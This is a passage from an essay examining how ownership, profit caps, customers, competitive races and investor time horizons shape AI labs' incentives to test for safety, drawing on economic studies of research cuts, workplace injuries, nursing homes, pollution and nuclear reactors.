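His other remedies have drawbacks too. A minimum-asset requirement for dangerous work would exclude some companies that could easily pay for the average damage but not the worst case. Direct safety regulation depends on the regulator knowing what to require. Criminal penalties can deter people who have no more money to lose, but they are costly to impose. Courts could also extend liability to other parties that have their own money and some control over the company. At an AI lab, a rich strategic investor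 would be an obvious candidate, and liability would give it a reason to ask about safety beyond protecting the value of its shares.

### Owners who hold a slice of everything

An index fund buys shares in nearly every listed company, so it also owns part of the companies that a lab might harm. Condon (2021) argues in *Externalities and the Common Owner* that such an owner should want a company to stop doing damage, even without a moral motive, whenever the owner's share of the cost of stopping is smaller than its share of the benefit to its other holdings. Suppose testing would cost a lab $2 billion and spare other listed companies $7 billion in expected losses. A fund that owned 5 per cent of the lab and of every other listed company would pay $100 million of the cost and avoid $350 million of the losses.

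In Condon's hypothetical example, the fund manager BlackRock forces Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40 per cent. Their shares fall by 20 per cent as a result, and BlackRock loses $6.3 billion. Using a standard economic model of climate change, Condon estimates that BlackRock would avoid $9.7 billion of damage to the rest of its portfolio over a century, so the intervention pays. She calls this an oversimplification because it leaves out how supply and demand would respond. If other producers sold the oil that Exxon and Chevron no longer did, BlackRock would still lose $6.3 billion but avoid much less damage.

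The size of the fund's stake in the lab matters as well. Call that stake a, and call its stake in every other listed company b. In the example, testing pays for the fund if the delay costs less than

$1 billion + $6 billion × (b ÷ a)

An investor with equal stakes in the lab and everything else has a limit of $7 billion. A fund with 30 per cent of the lab and 5 per cent of everything else has a limit of $2 billion, so it would just break even. For a founder who owns only the lab, the limit is again $1 billion. An investor with a stake big enough to influence a lab may therefore be too concentrated in it to care much about the rest of the market.

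Diversified owners also overlook some of the harm. In the example, $400 billion of it falls on households, governments and private companies, and none of that reduces the value of a share portfolio. If all $1,000 billion fell on those groups, a diversified owner would be no more cautious than someone who owned only the lab.

The fund also faces practical obstacles. It can't order the tests by itself, and shareholders who own little besides the lab would vote against them. Condon notes that concentrated shareholders of fossil fuel companies appeared to support climate proposals less than diversified institutions did. A fund manager often votes the same way for all its funds, which could harm customers whose fund invests only in the affected industry. Directors owe their duty to their own company, so diversified investors usually argue that a change would be good for that company.

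### When a cap on profits backfires

Limiting how much investors can earn, as OpenAI once did, looks like a simple way to make them less greedy. Weiss points out that it may also make them less willing to pay for safety. He returns to the $100 million startup that is considering a safety feature with an even chance of raising its value to $120 million or lowering it to $90 million. Juliette and Romeo each own half, but only Romeo's payout has a cap. Juliette expects to gain $2.5 million from the feature. Romeo's position depends on his cap:

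| Romeo's cap | If the feature fails | If it succeeds | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | None |
| $50 million | $45 million | $50 million | Loses $2.5 million |
| $500 million | $45 million | $60 million | Gains $2.5 million |

With a cap of $50 million, Romeo bears his share of the loss if a feature fails but gains nothing if it succeeds, so he opposes it even though it is good for both the company and the public. The cap also makes him reluctant to give up value today for the chance of a larger gain later, which spending on safety often requires.

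However, a cap discourages gambles in general, and sometimes the gamble is releasing early. Suppose the owner of the $100 billion lab can receive at most $50 billion. The extra $2 billion from releasing now would all go above the cap, so the owner would receive none of it. Testing first would prevent a 1 per cent chance of losing $50 billion, an expected gain of $0.5 billion for the owner. The capped owner would therefore test, whereas an uncapped long-term owner would release now. Weiss accepts that a cap helps when profit and safety conflict. His objection is strongest when the cap is close to what the owner expects to receive and the safety measure might also make money.

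A cap has even less effect on an investor who makes money elsewhere. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds that Weiss cites, only 11 per cent put financial goals above strategic ones. Such an investor can push for a fast release no matter how low the cap is.

### Customers who pay for accidents

Customers can give a lab a reason to invest in safety even if its owners are indifferent to harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing companies. In one example, travel agencies use a chatbot to answer travellers' questions. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. A safer model saves the agencies money, so they will pay more for it.

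The events in the model happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on making the model safer, for example by collecting more training data.
2. It bargains with each company over the fee.
3. Each company decides whether to do more safety training of its own.
4. The companies compete for customers.

Suppose better training would save ten agencies $30 million each, and the provider can bargain for half of the savings. It would collect $150 million in higher fees, so it would spend up to $150 million on training worth $300 million to its customers. The provider in Tsoy's model may underinvest for this reason. All the agencies would gain if they could jointly pay it to invest more, but each bargains separately. The provider invests more when it has more bargaining power and when it has more customers, because they all benefit from the same training.

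Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents. If a regulator moves existing liability from the customers to the provider, the provider raises its fees by the same amount and safety doesn't change. New liability gives everyone a stronger reason to prevent accidents but leaves them with less profit to spend on doing so. It improves safety if better training can prevent most of the accidents.

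Tsoy's model covers only lesser harms and explicitly excludes catastrophes. Travel agencies can learn what a safer chatbot is worth from frequent small mistakes, but nobody can learn the value of avoiding a $1,000 billion disaster that way. A customer can also go bankrupt, so it has the same reason as the lab to ignore damage it couldn't pay for. People who don't buy the lab's AI can't put pressure on the lab by withholding fees. Customers may therefore make labs quite careful about toxic language or bad advice but have little effect on how labs treat the gravest risks.

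### A rival that releases anyway

Now suppose the lab has a rival that is about to release an untested model with the same 2 per cent risk. If either model could cause a disaster on its own, the lab's tests still remove about one percentage point of risk. But customers go to the rival while the lab waits. If this raises the cost of the delay from $2 billion to $8 billion, the diversified owner will want the early release too, unless it also owns part of the rival and recovers some of the lost sales.

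The outcome is worse if only the first powerful model matters. If a lab delays to run tests, the rival's untested model comes first, so the chance of a disaster is 2 per cent whether or not the lab tests. The tests therefore have no value to any of the owners or to society.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much safety to add. As restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a team's score is its capability minus its safety, the highest score wins, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing. If a team's capability is 0.9 and its rival has a capability of 0.6 and adds no safety, the team can choose safety of just under 0.3 and still win. If its own capability is only 0.7, the limit falls to just under 0.1. According to the abstract of *Racing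 to the Precipice*, a disaster is more likely when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other, and when they know more about one another.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race because they fear coming second, however large the disaster would be. This can happen in the example if the rival's release would bring the same 2 per cent risk anyway. The lab then faces the same expected damage whether or not it waits, so its decision depends only on the profit it would lose by waiting.

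Labs have a better chance of avoiding disaster if they can watch each other and change course. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop developing at any time and that both lose their future profits if disaster strikes. When the risk is high enough compared with the profits from continuing, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop before the risk passes a certain point, because each knows the other will follow. If they find out slowly, or each suspects the other will never stop, they may race until disaster strikes. Information about rivals makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong's model, but it can end the race in this one because firms learn whether a rival has stopped, not just how strong it is. Faster information doesn't always help, though, because it can tempt each firm to wait for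 the other to stop first.

The owners' incentives still matter in a race. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that risk disaster when their technology gets ahead of safety research. The firms race if the risk is low, hold back if it is high, and may do either in between. Firms that care more about future profits hold back in a wider range of cases, and so would firms that bore some of society's losses. Patient owners, diversified owners and effective liability could therefore make restraint easier. However, the model has only two firms, and both know how dangerous the technology is, whereas real labs disagree about the danger.

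Two labs that would each release early on their own might also both prefer an agreement to wait and test. If each lab's model carries its own risk, testing both lowers the chance of a disaster by about two percentage points. Each lab's long-term owner then avoids about $2 billion of expected losses, instead of the $1 billion avoided if only one lab tests, and neither lab loses customers to the other.

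The labs' leaders have described their position similarly. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Altman and Elon Musk backed him, and Hassabis supported the general direction. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the leaders are saying that progress is too fast and that none of them can slow down alone.

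That claim is too strong if taken literally. Anthropic later slowed down alone when it postponed its next pretraining run in November 2026. A lab with a lead can give up some of it for safety, as the stronger team does in Armstrong's model. But it can't make the others wait, so it can delay only briefly.

Even talking about a joint slowdown carries legal risk. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that labs could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. The subscribers' suspicion has some basis,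 because competitors who agree to delay products can also use the agreement to keep prices high. A court would have to distinguish a pact that protects the public from one that protects the labs' profits, and the same owners could benefit from either.

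## Do short-horizon investors make companies less careful?

In Stein's theory, managers who will soon sell some of their shares cut spending whose benefits investors can't see. Economists have since tested this on listed companies, and those whose investors trade a lot do seem somewhat more willing to cut research to report higher profits. It is much less clear that they are more careless about hurting people, because most of the studies measure research budgets, not accidents. The evidence comes from listed companies in general, not from frontier labs.

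### How economists measure patience

Researchers cannot observe how long an investor intends to keep a share, so they infer it from past trading. Institutions that manage more than $100 million of US securities must report their holdings every quarter. *Identifying and Attracting the "Right" Investors* (Bushee, 2004) used these reports to sort institutions into three classes by how steadily they held their shares and how large their stakes were. Transient institutions trade often and hold small stakes. Dedicated institutions keep large stakes in a few companies. Quasi-indexers hold small stakes in many companies and rarely trade them, much like an index fund. Between 1983 and 2002, 31 per cent of institutions were transient, 8 per cent were dedicated and 61 per cent were quasi-indexers.

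Bushee gives a typical member of each class, with figures for 2001:

| | Numeric Investors (transient) | Berkshire Hathaway (dedicated) | CalPERS, a Californian pension fund (quasi-indexer) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of portfolio sold each quarter | 73.7% | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| Share of its stocks held for at least two years | 25.1% | 75.0% | 98.1% |
| Average stake in a company | 0.4% | 10.9% | 0.8% |
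| Number of stocks | 501 | 26 | 1,988 |

An investor's legal form is a poor guide to its patience. Bushee classed 30 per cent of pension funds and endowments as transient, not far below the 37 per cent for investment advisers.

Gaspar, Massa and Matos (2005), in *Shareholder investment horizons and the market for corporate control*, use a sliding scale instead of classes. They calculate each investor's churn rate for a quarter, which simplifies to

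churn rate = Σ |N₁ − N₀| P₁ ÷ Σ ½(N₁P₁ + N₀P₀)

N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of shares the investor held in a company at the start and end of the quarter, P₀ and P₁ are the share prices at those times, and Σ sums over the companies in the portfolio. The rate is the value of everything the investor bought or sold divided by the average value of its portfolio.

Suppose prices stay the same and two investors each own $100 million of shares. In one quarter, the first sells $40 million of its shares and buys others with the money. Its trades add up to $80 million, so its churn rate is 0.8. The second sells $5 million and reinvests it, for a rate of 0.1. Each replacement counts as both a sale and a purchase, so half the churn rate is the fraction of the portfolio that the investor replaces each quarter. At these rates, the first investor keeps a share for about seven and a half months on average,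 and the second for five years.

To describe a company, Gaspar and colleagues average its institutional investors' churn rates over a year and weight them by the size of each investor's stake. If the first investor owns a quarter of the institutions' shares in a company and the second owns the rest, the company's score is

0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275

which corresponds to a holding period of about 22 months. In their data the typical period was 15 months.

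These measures are crude. Garel (2019) points out that they assume that investors will keep trading as they have in the past and that each investor has much the same horizon for everything it owns. A fund that trades often but has held one company's shares for a decade would still count as a short-term owner of that company. Large fund managers also often move between Bushee's classes from one year to the next, according to Wharton's *Institutional Investor Classification Data*, so a company can appear to gain transient owners even when nobody has traded its shares.

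### Cutting research to report a profit

A company usually has to deduct research spending from this year's profit, although the benefits may take years to arrive. Cutting research is therefore a quick way to report higher earnings. Safety testing also has early costs and late, barely visible benefits, so evidence about research budgets offers at least some indication of how companies treat testing.

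In *The Influence of Institutional Investors on Myopic R&D Investment Behavior*, Bushee (1998) studied companies between 1983 and 1994 that could avoid a fall in earnings by cutting research spending. Managers were less likely to make the cut when institutions owned more of the company's shares. Bushee attributes this to professional investors' ability to recognise when a company has raised its profit by giving up useful research. But managers were significantly more likely to make the cut when transient institutions, which trade shares frequently, held extremely large stakes.

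Transient institutions can encourage the cut without asking for it. Bushee describes later work by Bin Ke and Kathy Petroni, who found that these institutions bought heavily while a company's earnings kept rising and began to sell when a fall was coming, often up to a quarter before the company announced it. A manager who wants to keep the share price up therefore has a reason to keep earnings rising for as long as possible.

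Bushee's result could also arise without any pressure from investors. A company running out of good research projects might cut its research budget and attract short-term traders for unrelated reasons. In *Short-Term Investors, Long-Term Investments, and Firm Value*, Cremers, Pareek and Sautner (2019) tried to avoid this problem by studying companies that had just joined the Russell 2000, an index of smaller US companies ranked roughly 1,000th to 3,000th by market value. When a company joins, investors trade its shares because of the index, even though they have learned nothing new about its research from the change.

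After a company joined the index from below, the average stake held by transient institutions rose by 1.9 percentage points, from 8.5 per cent. Cremers and colleagues compared the companies that gained many transient owners with those that gained few. The first group cut their research rate by 1.3 percentage points relative to the second, and their earnings rose by 4.7 per cent of assets. Share prices rose at the companies that cut research, then fell back over the following years, most of all where transient ownership had jumped. If the cuts had only removed waste, the higher prices should have lasted.

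This is better evidence than a simple correlation because the index rules determine which companies join. But it isn't an experiment, because short-term traders still choose which new members to buy, and they may have chosen companies they already expected to raise profits. The rise in earnings also looks too large for research cuts alone to explain.

The paper's results changed between versions, which is another reason for caution about its details. In their 2017 draft, Cremers and colleagues mainly measured how long institutions had held each stock, and found that the short-term investors left after a few years and research spending recovered. In the final version, they used Bushee's classes and found that the transient owners stayed and the cuts lasted. The effect in the draft was also modest, with research spending 0.28 per cent lower when institutions had held the stock for about eight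 months less. Both versions support the view that short-term investors encourage research cuts, but the cuts were temporary only in the draft.

### Executives who are about to sell

The most convincing evidence that a short horizon changes decisions concerns executives, not investors. Boards pay chief executives partly in shares and options that can't be sold or used until they vest. The board usually sets the vesting dates years in advance, so a large vesting this quarter is unlikely to be a response to the company's current prospects.

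Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, used this fact to study 26,724 quarters of data on US chief executives from 2006 to 2010. When the amount of equity an executive had vesting was one standard deviation higher, growth in investment fell by an annual 0.2 per cent of the company's assets. That equalled 11 per cent of the average investment rate, or about $1.8 million a year for the median company, which had $856 million of assets. In the same quarters, executives sold more shares, and their companies were more likely to issue optimistic earnings forecasts and to later announce results that narrowly beat analysts' forecasts.

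Edmans and colleagues considered two less troubling explanations. The result held when they counted only shares granted at least two years earlier, which makes it less likely that boards had timed the vesting dates to match a decline in investment opportunities. The companies also showed no sign of becoming more efficient in other ways, as they might have if executives had been cutting waste. The effect was generally weaker at companies with more large shareholders, who have a reason to look beyond the current quarter's earnings.

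They also cite a 2005 survey in which 80 per cent of managers said they would cut discretionary spending on research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Maintenance is the item closest to safety, since postponing factory repairs can lead to injuries. However, the question covered all three kinds of spending together, and managers' answers to a survey are weaker evidence than their actions.

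Proof that short-horizon investors reduce spending would not show that the lost spending was worthwhile. Edmans (2019), in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, notes that it is difficult to show that a cut reduces a company's long-run value. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (2026) suggests that managers who know their company's troubles are temporary may cut investment to raise earnings and convince investors that the company is sound. After a 2003 scandal over mutual funds' trading put pressure on the share prices of companies that the funds owned, companies with more of these owners became more likely to meet or narrowly beat forecasts by cutting research. Such cuts may be good management, but if a lab cut its safety tests for the same reason, the public would face the same danger whether or not the lab's investors were shortsighted.

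Flammer and Bansal (2016), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, studied how lengthening executives' horizons affects a company, using shareholder proposals to tie executives' pay to long-term results. A company where such a proposal wins 50.1 per cent of the vote should be much like one where it wins 49.9 per cent, so a narrow result assigns long-term pay almost at random. On the day of the meeting, shares in companies where a proposal narrowly passed gained 1.14 per cent relative to those in companies where one narrowly failed. Profitability fell slightly in the next year and then rose. The companies also spent more on research and received higher ratings for social performance, especially for their treatment of employees and the environment.

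This design shows cause and effect, at least for companies near the 50 per cent line. Flammer and Bansal warn that the companies they studied resemble other large listed companies with activist shareholders, but may not resemble the rest. The social ratings also measure safety less directly than they might seem to, because a rating can improve when a company adopts policies and publishes more about them, even if its workers suffer as many injuries as before.

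### Do patient investors make companies careful, or choose careful ones?

*Corporate ESG Profiles and Investor Horizons* (Starks, Venkat and Zhu, 2021) examines which investors are attracted to companies with good environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, and finds that long-term investors own more of these companies. The 2026 version, published in the *Journal of Finance*, adds that long-term investors tend to be patient when a company reports poor earnings but sell quickly after an environmental or social incident.

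If patient investors bought shares in careful companies and sold them after a serious accident, they would end up owning careful companies even if they had never influenced one. Anyone who later compared owners with accident records would find that companies with patient investors had fewer accidents, and might wrongly conclude that finding more patient investors would prevent accidents.

The sales could still encourage some care. If enough investors sell after an accident, the share price falls, and executives who own shares have a reason to prevent the next one. But investors can react only to incidents they hear about, so the threat of a sell-off also gives executives a reason to keep incidents quiet. That might be easier than preventing them at an AI lab, where outsiders see little of what happens during testing.

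There is more evidence that investors' horizons affect misconduct when the victims are shareholders. Harford, Kecskés and Mansi (2018), in *Do long-term investors improve corporate decision making?*, conclude that long-term investors restrain earnings manipulation and financial fraud. Their sample covered about 3,000 companies over nearly 30 years, according to Pamplin Magazine's *Forever investors boost shareholder return*. Harford and colleagues attribute the results to long-term investors' supervision of managers, which they expect to raise the value of the shares.

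The same investors also discouraged several kinds of investment and encouraged companies to pay out more cash, while the quantity and quality of innovation increased. Their patience therefore meant stopping managers from wasting shareholders' money, rather than spending more on everything with a distant reward. Long-term holders have much more reason to object when a company overstates its profits, which cheats shareholders, than when a profitable practice endangers strangers.

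In a study of 3,814 takeover bids between 1980 and 1999, Gaspar and colleagues found signs that short-term investors supervise managers weakly. Target shareholders received a premium about 3 percentage points lower when the target's investors typically held shares for 11 months instead of 15. Buyers with short-term shareholders performed worse after their acquisitions, by as much as 8 per cent a year for three years. Gaspar and colleagues suggest that investors who will soon sell don't bother to supervise managers, who can then make deals that suit themselves. Weak supervision could make a lab either more or less careful, depending on what its managers want. Founders who feared their own technology, for example, might welcome inattentive shareholders because they would be freer to act cautiously.

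None of these studies counts injuries, product recalls or deaths. Their closest measures of harm are ESG ratings and fraud, and neither is very close. Records of penalties would be a better guide to what companies do. *Corporate social responsibility and insider horizon* (2024) uses such records from the Violation Tracker database, but it studies the horizons of company insiders, so it can't show how outside investors affect companies' behavior.

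### The case against worrying about short-termism

Bebchuk (2021), who also worked on the study of 110 company sales, calls short-termism a "bogeyman". He has long disputed the idea that boards create more long-term value when protected from shareholders. A manager who blames impatient investors for his poor results may want to escape their criticism.

A broader objection is that patient investors can offset the effect of impatient ones on a company's share price. Impatient sellers need buyers, and the price depends on what those buyers expect. If traders undervalue a promising research project, patient investors can buy the shares cheaply and wait. Investors have sometimes waited years for profits. Amazon listed in 1997 and made its first annual profit in 2003, and Tesla listed in 2010 and made its first in 2020. AI labs have also raised enormous sums while losing money.

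Broad studies of institutional investors partly support the sceptics. *Do institutional investors exacerbate managerial myopia?* examined more than 2,500 US companies between 1988 and 1994, and found that those with more institutional owners spent more on research and equipment than others in their industries. Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales, in *Innovation and institutional ownership*, found more innovation at such companies. They also found that chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs after a fall in profits when institutions owned much of the company, which may make it safer for them to back risky projects. Quasi-indexers, which rarely sell, had no effect on innovation, perhaps because they also rarely get involved in the companies they own.

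These findings are compatible with Bushee's, because he too found that institutions usually discouraged research cuts. Cuts became more likely only when a particular kind of institution held an exceptionally large stake. Funding for famous loss-making companies doesn't rule out this effect, since investors can be generous to Amazon and still punish a little-known manufacturer for missing a quarterly forecast. On balance, short-term pressure probably changes decisions at some companies, usually by modest amounts. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that stock markets in general prevent companies from planning ahead.

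The dispute also leaves out controlling shareholders. Vos and Monnens (2024) observe that researchers have paid them little attention, possibly because research has concentrated on the US and UK. A controlling shareholder can ignore many of the traders who worry an ordinary chief executive. At Anthropic, for instance, traders could lower the share price by selling but could not outvote the co-founders.

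Even if the sceptics are wrong and impatient investors do make companies less careful, a patient owner can ignore harm to outsiders, as the long-term owner did in the earlier example of a delayed release.

### What patience would mean at a frontier lab

Investors can see a new model more easily than a skipped test, so impatient ones are more likely to push a frontier lab to release a model before its next sale of shares than to demand that it cut research to report a profit this quarter. This is a plausible extension of the research on earnings targets, but none of these studies tested it.

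The studies also generally treat a company that protects its research budget as farsighted. An AI lab spends much of that budget on making models more capable, so an owner who protects it may be speeding up the work that worries people. Flammer and Bansal found that long-term pay led companies to produce more patents that turned out to be either hits or flops, and to explore more unfamiliar fields. Such risk-taking is less welcome if a failed experiment can escape onto other companies' computers than if it only wastes a research budget.

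A patient investor may also care more about winning a race. Suppose the winner of the AI market would earn an extra $10 billion a year for twenty years, and stopping to run more tests would reduce a lab's chance of winning by 2 percentage points. For an owner who plans to keep the shares throughout, the delay costs 2 per cent of $200 billion, or $4 billion, before any discount for the wait. In the earlier example, the tests saved the lab's long-term owner only $1 billion. Because this owner is patient, both the danger to the lab and the prize matter, but the prize matters more. An owner who expected to sell next year, to a buyer who judged the lab on that year's profits, would care little about either.

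The usual measures would be misleading for many of a lab's investors too. A venture fund that can't yet sell its stake has a churn rate near zero, so it looks as patient as Berkshire Hathaway even if it is counting on a stock-market listing next year. The reports behind these measures don't cover shares in private companies, and Anthropic listed its shares too recently to have a year of trading data.

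A lab could try to attract patient shareholders by telling investors what to expect. When Google, which now owns Google DeepMind, went public in 2004, its founders warned investors in a letter that the company would sacrifice short-term results for opportunities that served shareholders' long-term interests. Bushee quotes the letter as an example of a company trying to avoid pressure from quarterly forecasts. Like most such promises, it still concerned shareholders' interests.

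Long-term pay, the remedy with the best evidence behind it, has a similar limitation. An executive whose reward depends on the share price in ten years still has a strong incentive to beat rival labs. For pay to encourage caution about harm to outsiders, a board would have to tie some of it to that harm, for instance by withholding shares for several years and cancelling them after a serious incident. That would give the executive another reason to hide incidents, so someone outside management would need to record them.

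## Are safety records worse under some kinds of owner?

Researchers who measure injuries, deaths and pollution have not found one kind of owner that is always the most careless. Injuries fell at publicly traded companies after private equity funds bought them, but more patients died at nursing homes bought by similar funds. The difference seems to depend on whether harming people costs the owner money. All of this evidence comes from industries other than AI.

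### Injuries at work

A private equity fund buys whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aims to sell them at a profit within several years. If owners who are eager for profit and plan to sell soon neglect safety, the companies they buy should have worse injury records.

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) studies private equity funds' purchases of listed US companies between 1997 and 2007. It uses a government survey based on logs in which employers must record any injury that needs more than first aid. It compares each acquired workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry, from four years before the purchase to four years after.

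Before the purchases, the workplaces had about 6.7 injuries a year for every 100 employees. Afterwards, that rate fell by 0.74 to 1.00 relative to the comparison group, or 11 to 15 per cent. The fall appeared in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth, which makes sense if managers need time to change how people work.

A company can also lower its injury rate by not reporting injuries, so Cohn and colleagues checked the results of surprise government inspections. Before the purchases, inspectors found a serious violation in about 33 per cent of inspections. Afterwards, that share fell by a fifth to a third, so at least part of the improvement was probably real.

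Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners collected more information and watched operations more closely. Injuries fell further at companies that many analysts had followed and that fast-trading institutions had owned. This fits the idea that short-term investors discourage spending on safety, but Cohn and colleagues call the link speculative because those companies may have been unusual in other ways. Injuries are a more direct measure of harm than the research budgets examined in other studies.

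The main weakness is that funds choose what to buy, and they may pick companies whose problems they know how to fix. In that case, the same owners would do less good elsewhere. Injury rates at the two groups of workplaces followed similar paths before the purchases, which makes this less worrying but doesn't rule it out. Also, most workplace injuries are sprains, falls and cuts, and a company can get better at preventing those without getting better at preventing an explosion.

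*Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (2022) found that listed companies have fewer injuries than comparable private ones, which is surprising if leaving the stock market makes companies safer. The paper attributes the difference to outside scrutiny. Journalists write more about safety at listed companies, and regulators are more likely to give them non-routine inspections and impose larger penalties for violations. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones. Better management before listing would not easily explain that rise, though the overall difference in injuries could still partly reflect which companies choose to list.

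The two findings are compatible. Reporters watch a listed company's accidents, and traders watch its earnings. When a private equity fund takes the company private, the traders are gone and the new owner supervises it closely. An independent private company may have neither press scrutiny nor a fund supervising it. Going public should therefore help most with dangers that outsiders can notice and write about.

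### Deaths in nursing homes

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examined about 12,400 for-profit US nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity funds bought 1,674 of them. The study followed 4.2 million short-stay patients covered by Medicare, the government insurance programme for older people, and recorded who died during the stay or in the 90 days after it.

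Deaths rose by only about 2 per cent after the purchases. But the homes had also begun to admit healthier patients, who were less likely to die whoever owned the home. To account for this, Gupta and colleagues used the fact that most patients go to a nearby home, typically less than five miles away, so a patient's address partly determines who owns the nursing home she goes to. If living closer to a private equity home affects her survival only by making her more likely to go there, then comparing deaths between neighbourhoods can show the owner's effect.

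Living five miles closer to a private equity home, relative to the alternatives, raised the chance of going to one by 2.6 percentage points, and going to one raised the chance of death by about 2 percentage points. Together, these imply about one extra death for every 1,900 patients who lived that much closer, a difference so small that the method needs millions of patients to detect it. The 2-point increase in the chance of death is 11 per cent of the average death rate, and Gupta and colleagues estimate that it amounted to 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years.

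They also found evidence of how this happened. Nursing assistants, who help patients wash, walk and use the toilet, worked 3 per cent fewer hours per patient. The homes employed more registered nurses, who do more of the medical work, and deaths rose proportionately less among the sickest patients (8 per cent) than among the others (14 per cent). The homes' interest payments more than tripled.

The owners lost little business when quality fell. The average nursing home gets three-quarters of its revenue from the government, and patients and their families respond weakly, if at all, to published quality ratings. Quality fell mainly in homes that relied more than average on Medicare.

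The estimate applies most directly to patients who choose a nursing home because it is close, and they may be the least able to shop around. Further analysis by Gupta and colleagues suggested a similar average effect for other patients, with small benefits for some. The study doesn't fully account for the fact that funds choose which homes to buy. Gupta and colleagues also cite research finding that private equity owners increased nurse staffing in homes that faced more competition and reduced it in homes that faced less.

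Hospitals have had similar problems under private equity ownership, which raised patient complications by 25 per cent and cut staff by 11.6 per cent, according to research cited in a review by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2026). But restaurants' health ratings improved after private equity funds bought them, according to a study by Shai Bernstein and Albert Sheen cited by Cohn and colleagues. Unlike most frail patients recovering from an operation, diners can easily go elsewhere if a restaurant is dirty.

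### Pollution

Greenhouse gas emissions are a purer test of whether owners care about harm to others, because the damage spreads over the whole world and the polluter bears almost none of it. Hart and Zingales's theory of amoral drift predicts that listed companies, with their scattered shareholders, will behave worse than companies with a few committed owners.

Shive and Forster (2019), in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, compared pollution by listed and private companies using US government records from 2007 to 2016. Private companies without a private equity owner were less likely than listed companies to incur environmental penalties. They also emitted about a third less, after allowing for industry, state, size, debt and other differences, and the gap was 72 per cent among the largest emitters. Companies owned by private equity funds polluted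 about as much as listed ones.

That is roughly what Hart and Zingales would expect, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Independent private companies made up only 8.4 per cent of the sample with emissions data. Many of those in the energy business were customer-owned cooperatives, and regulators often control their prices. Such cooperatives have little in common with a founder-controlled startup. The result also depends on Shive and Forster's statistical adjustments. In the unadjusted data, independent private companies emitted more per dollar of revenue than listed companies, partly because more of them were in dirty industries.

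Among listed companies, those with more mutual fund ownership emitted less. Condon's argument about diversified owners may explain this. *Firm Ownership and Pollution* offers another possible explanation, that a small shareholder gives up less profit than a large one for the same clean air. Suppose that a cut in emissions would cost a company $10 million and be worth ten cents to each of a country's 300 million people, or $30 million in total. Someone who owned half the company would lose $5 million and gain ten cents, so she would oppose the cut. If everyone owned an equal share instead, each person would lose about three cents and gain ten, so they would all vote for it.

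Hart and Zingales showed that the same small shareholders might still sell to a polluter who offered a good price. Their theory and this one therefore make different predictions about scattered ownership, depending on whether shareholders can vote on the harm or only trade their shares.

### Reactors and banks

Of these cases, nuclear power is the closest to the gravest worries about AI, because the accidents that matter most are rare and enormous. In the late 1990s many US states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, but the new owners had to sell at the market price, and people feared they would skimp on safety.

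Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that were sold with those that weren't. After the sales, the sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced more electricity. Hausman suggests that the new owners took more care because they lost sales whenever a reactor shut down. Reactors are expensive to build but cheap to run, so each hour of lost sales meant a large loss of profit. The old utilities had less to lose because they could recover their costs through regulated prices.

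Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, questioned how much safety improved. They corrected what they considered errors in Hausman's data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply the same year. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, these records don't show the feared decline in safety.

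The sales also put more reactors under the same owners. Davis and Wolfram note in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that the three largest companies came to control more than a third of US nuclear capacity. A company that runs a dozen reactors can learn from each of them, so experience may explain some of what Hausman attributes to the profit motive.

Nobody could measure the risk of a meltdown, so Hausman assumed that reactors with fewer small incidents were also less likely to have a catastrophe. She acknowledged the limits of this assumption. Limited liability also leaves owners with too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, and her explanation depends on a regulator that will close an unsafe plant. She warned that an owner who expected to close a plant soon might skip repairs, because few future profits would be left to protect.

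Banks show what can happen when owners keep the gains from risk and others absorb much of the loss. Luc Laeven and Ross Levine, in *Bank Governance, Regulation and Risk Taking* (2009), studied more than 250 banks in 48 countries. They measured each bank's safety with a Z-score:

Z = (average return on assets + equity as a share of assets) ÷ standard deviation of returns

A bank that earns an average of 1 per cent on its assets, has equity worth 9 per cent of them and has returns with a standard deviation of 2 per cent scores 5. This means its returns would have to fall five standard deviations below average to wipe out its equity. If riskier loans raised the standard deviation to 4 per cent, the score would drop to 2.5.

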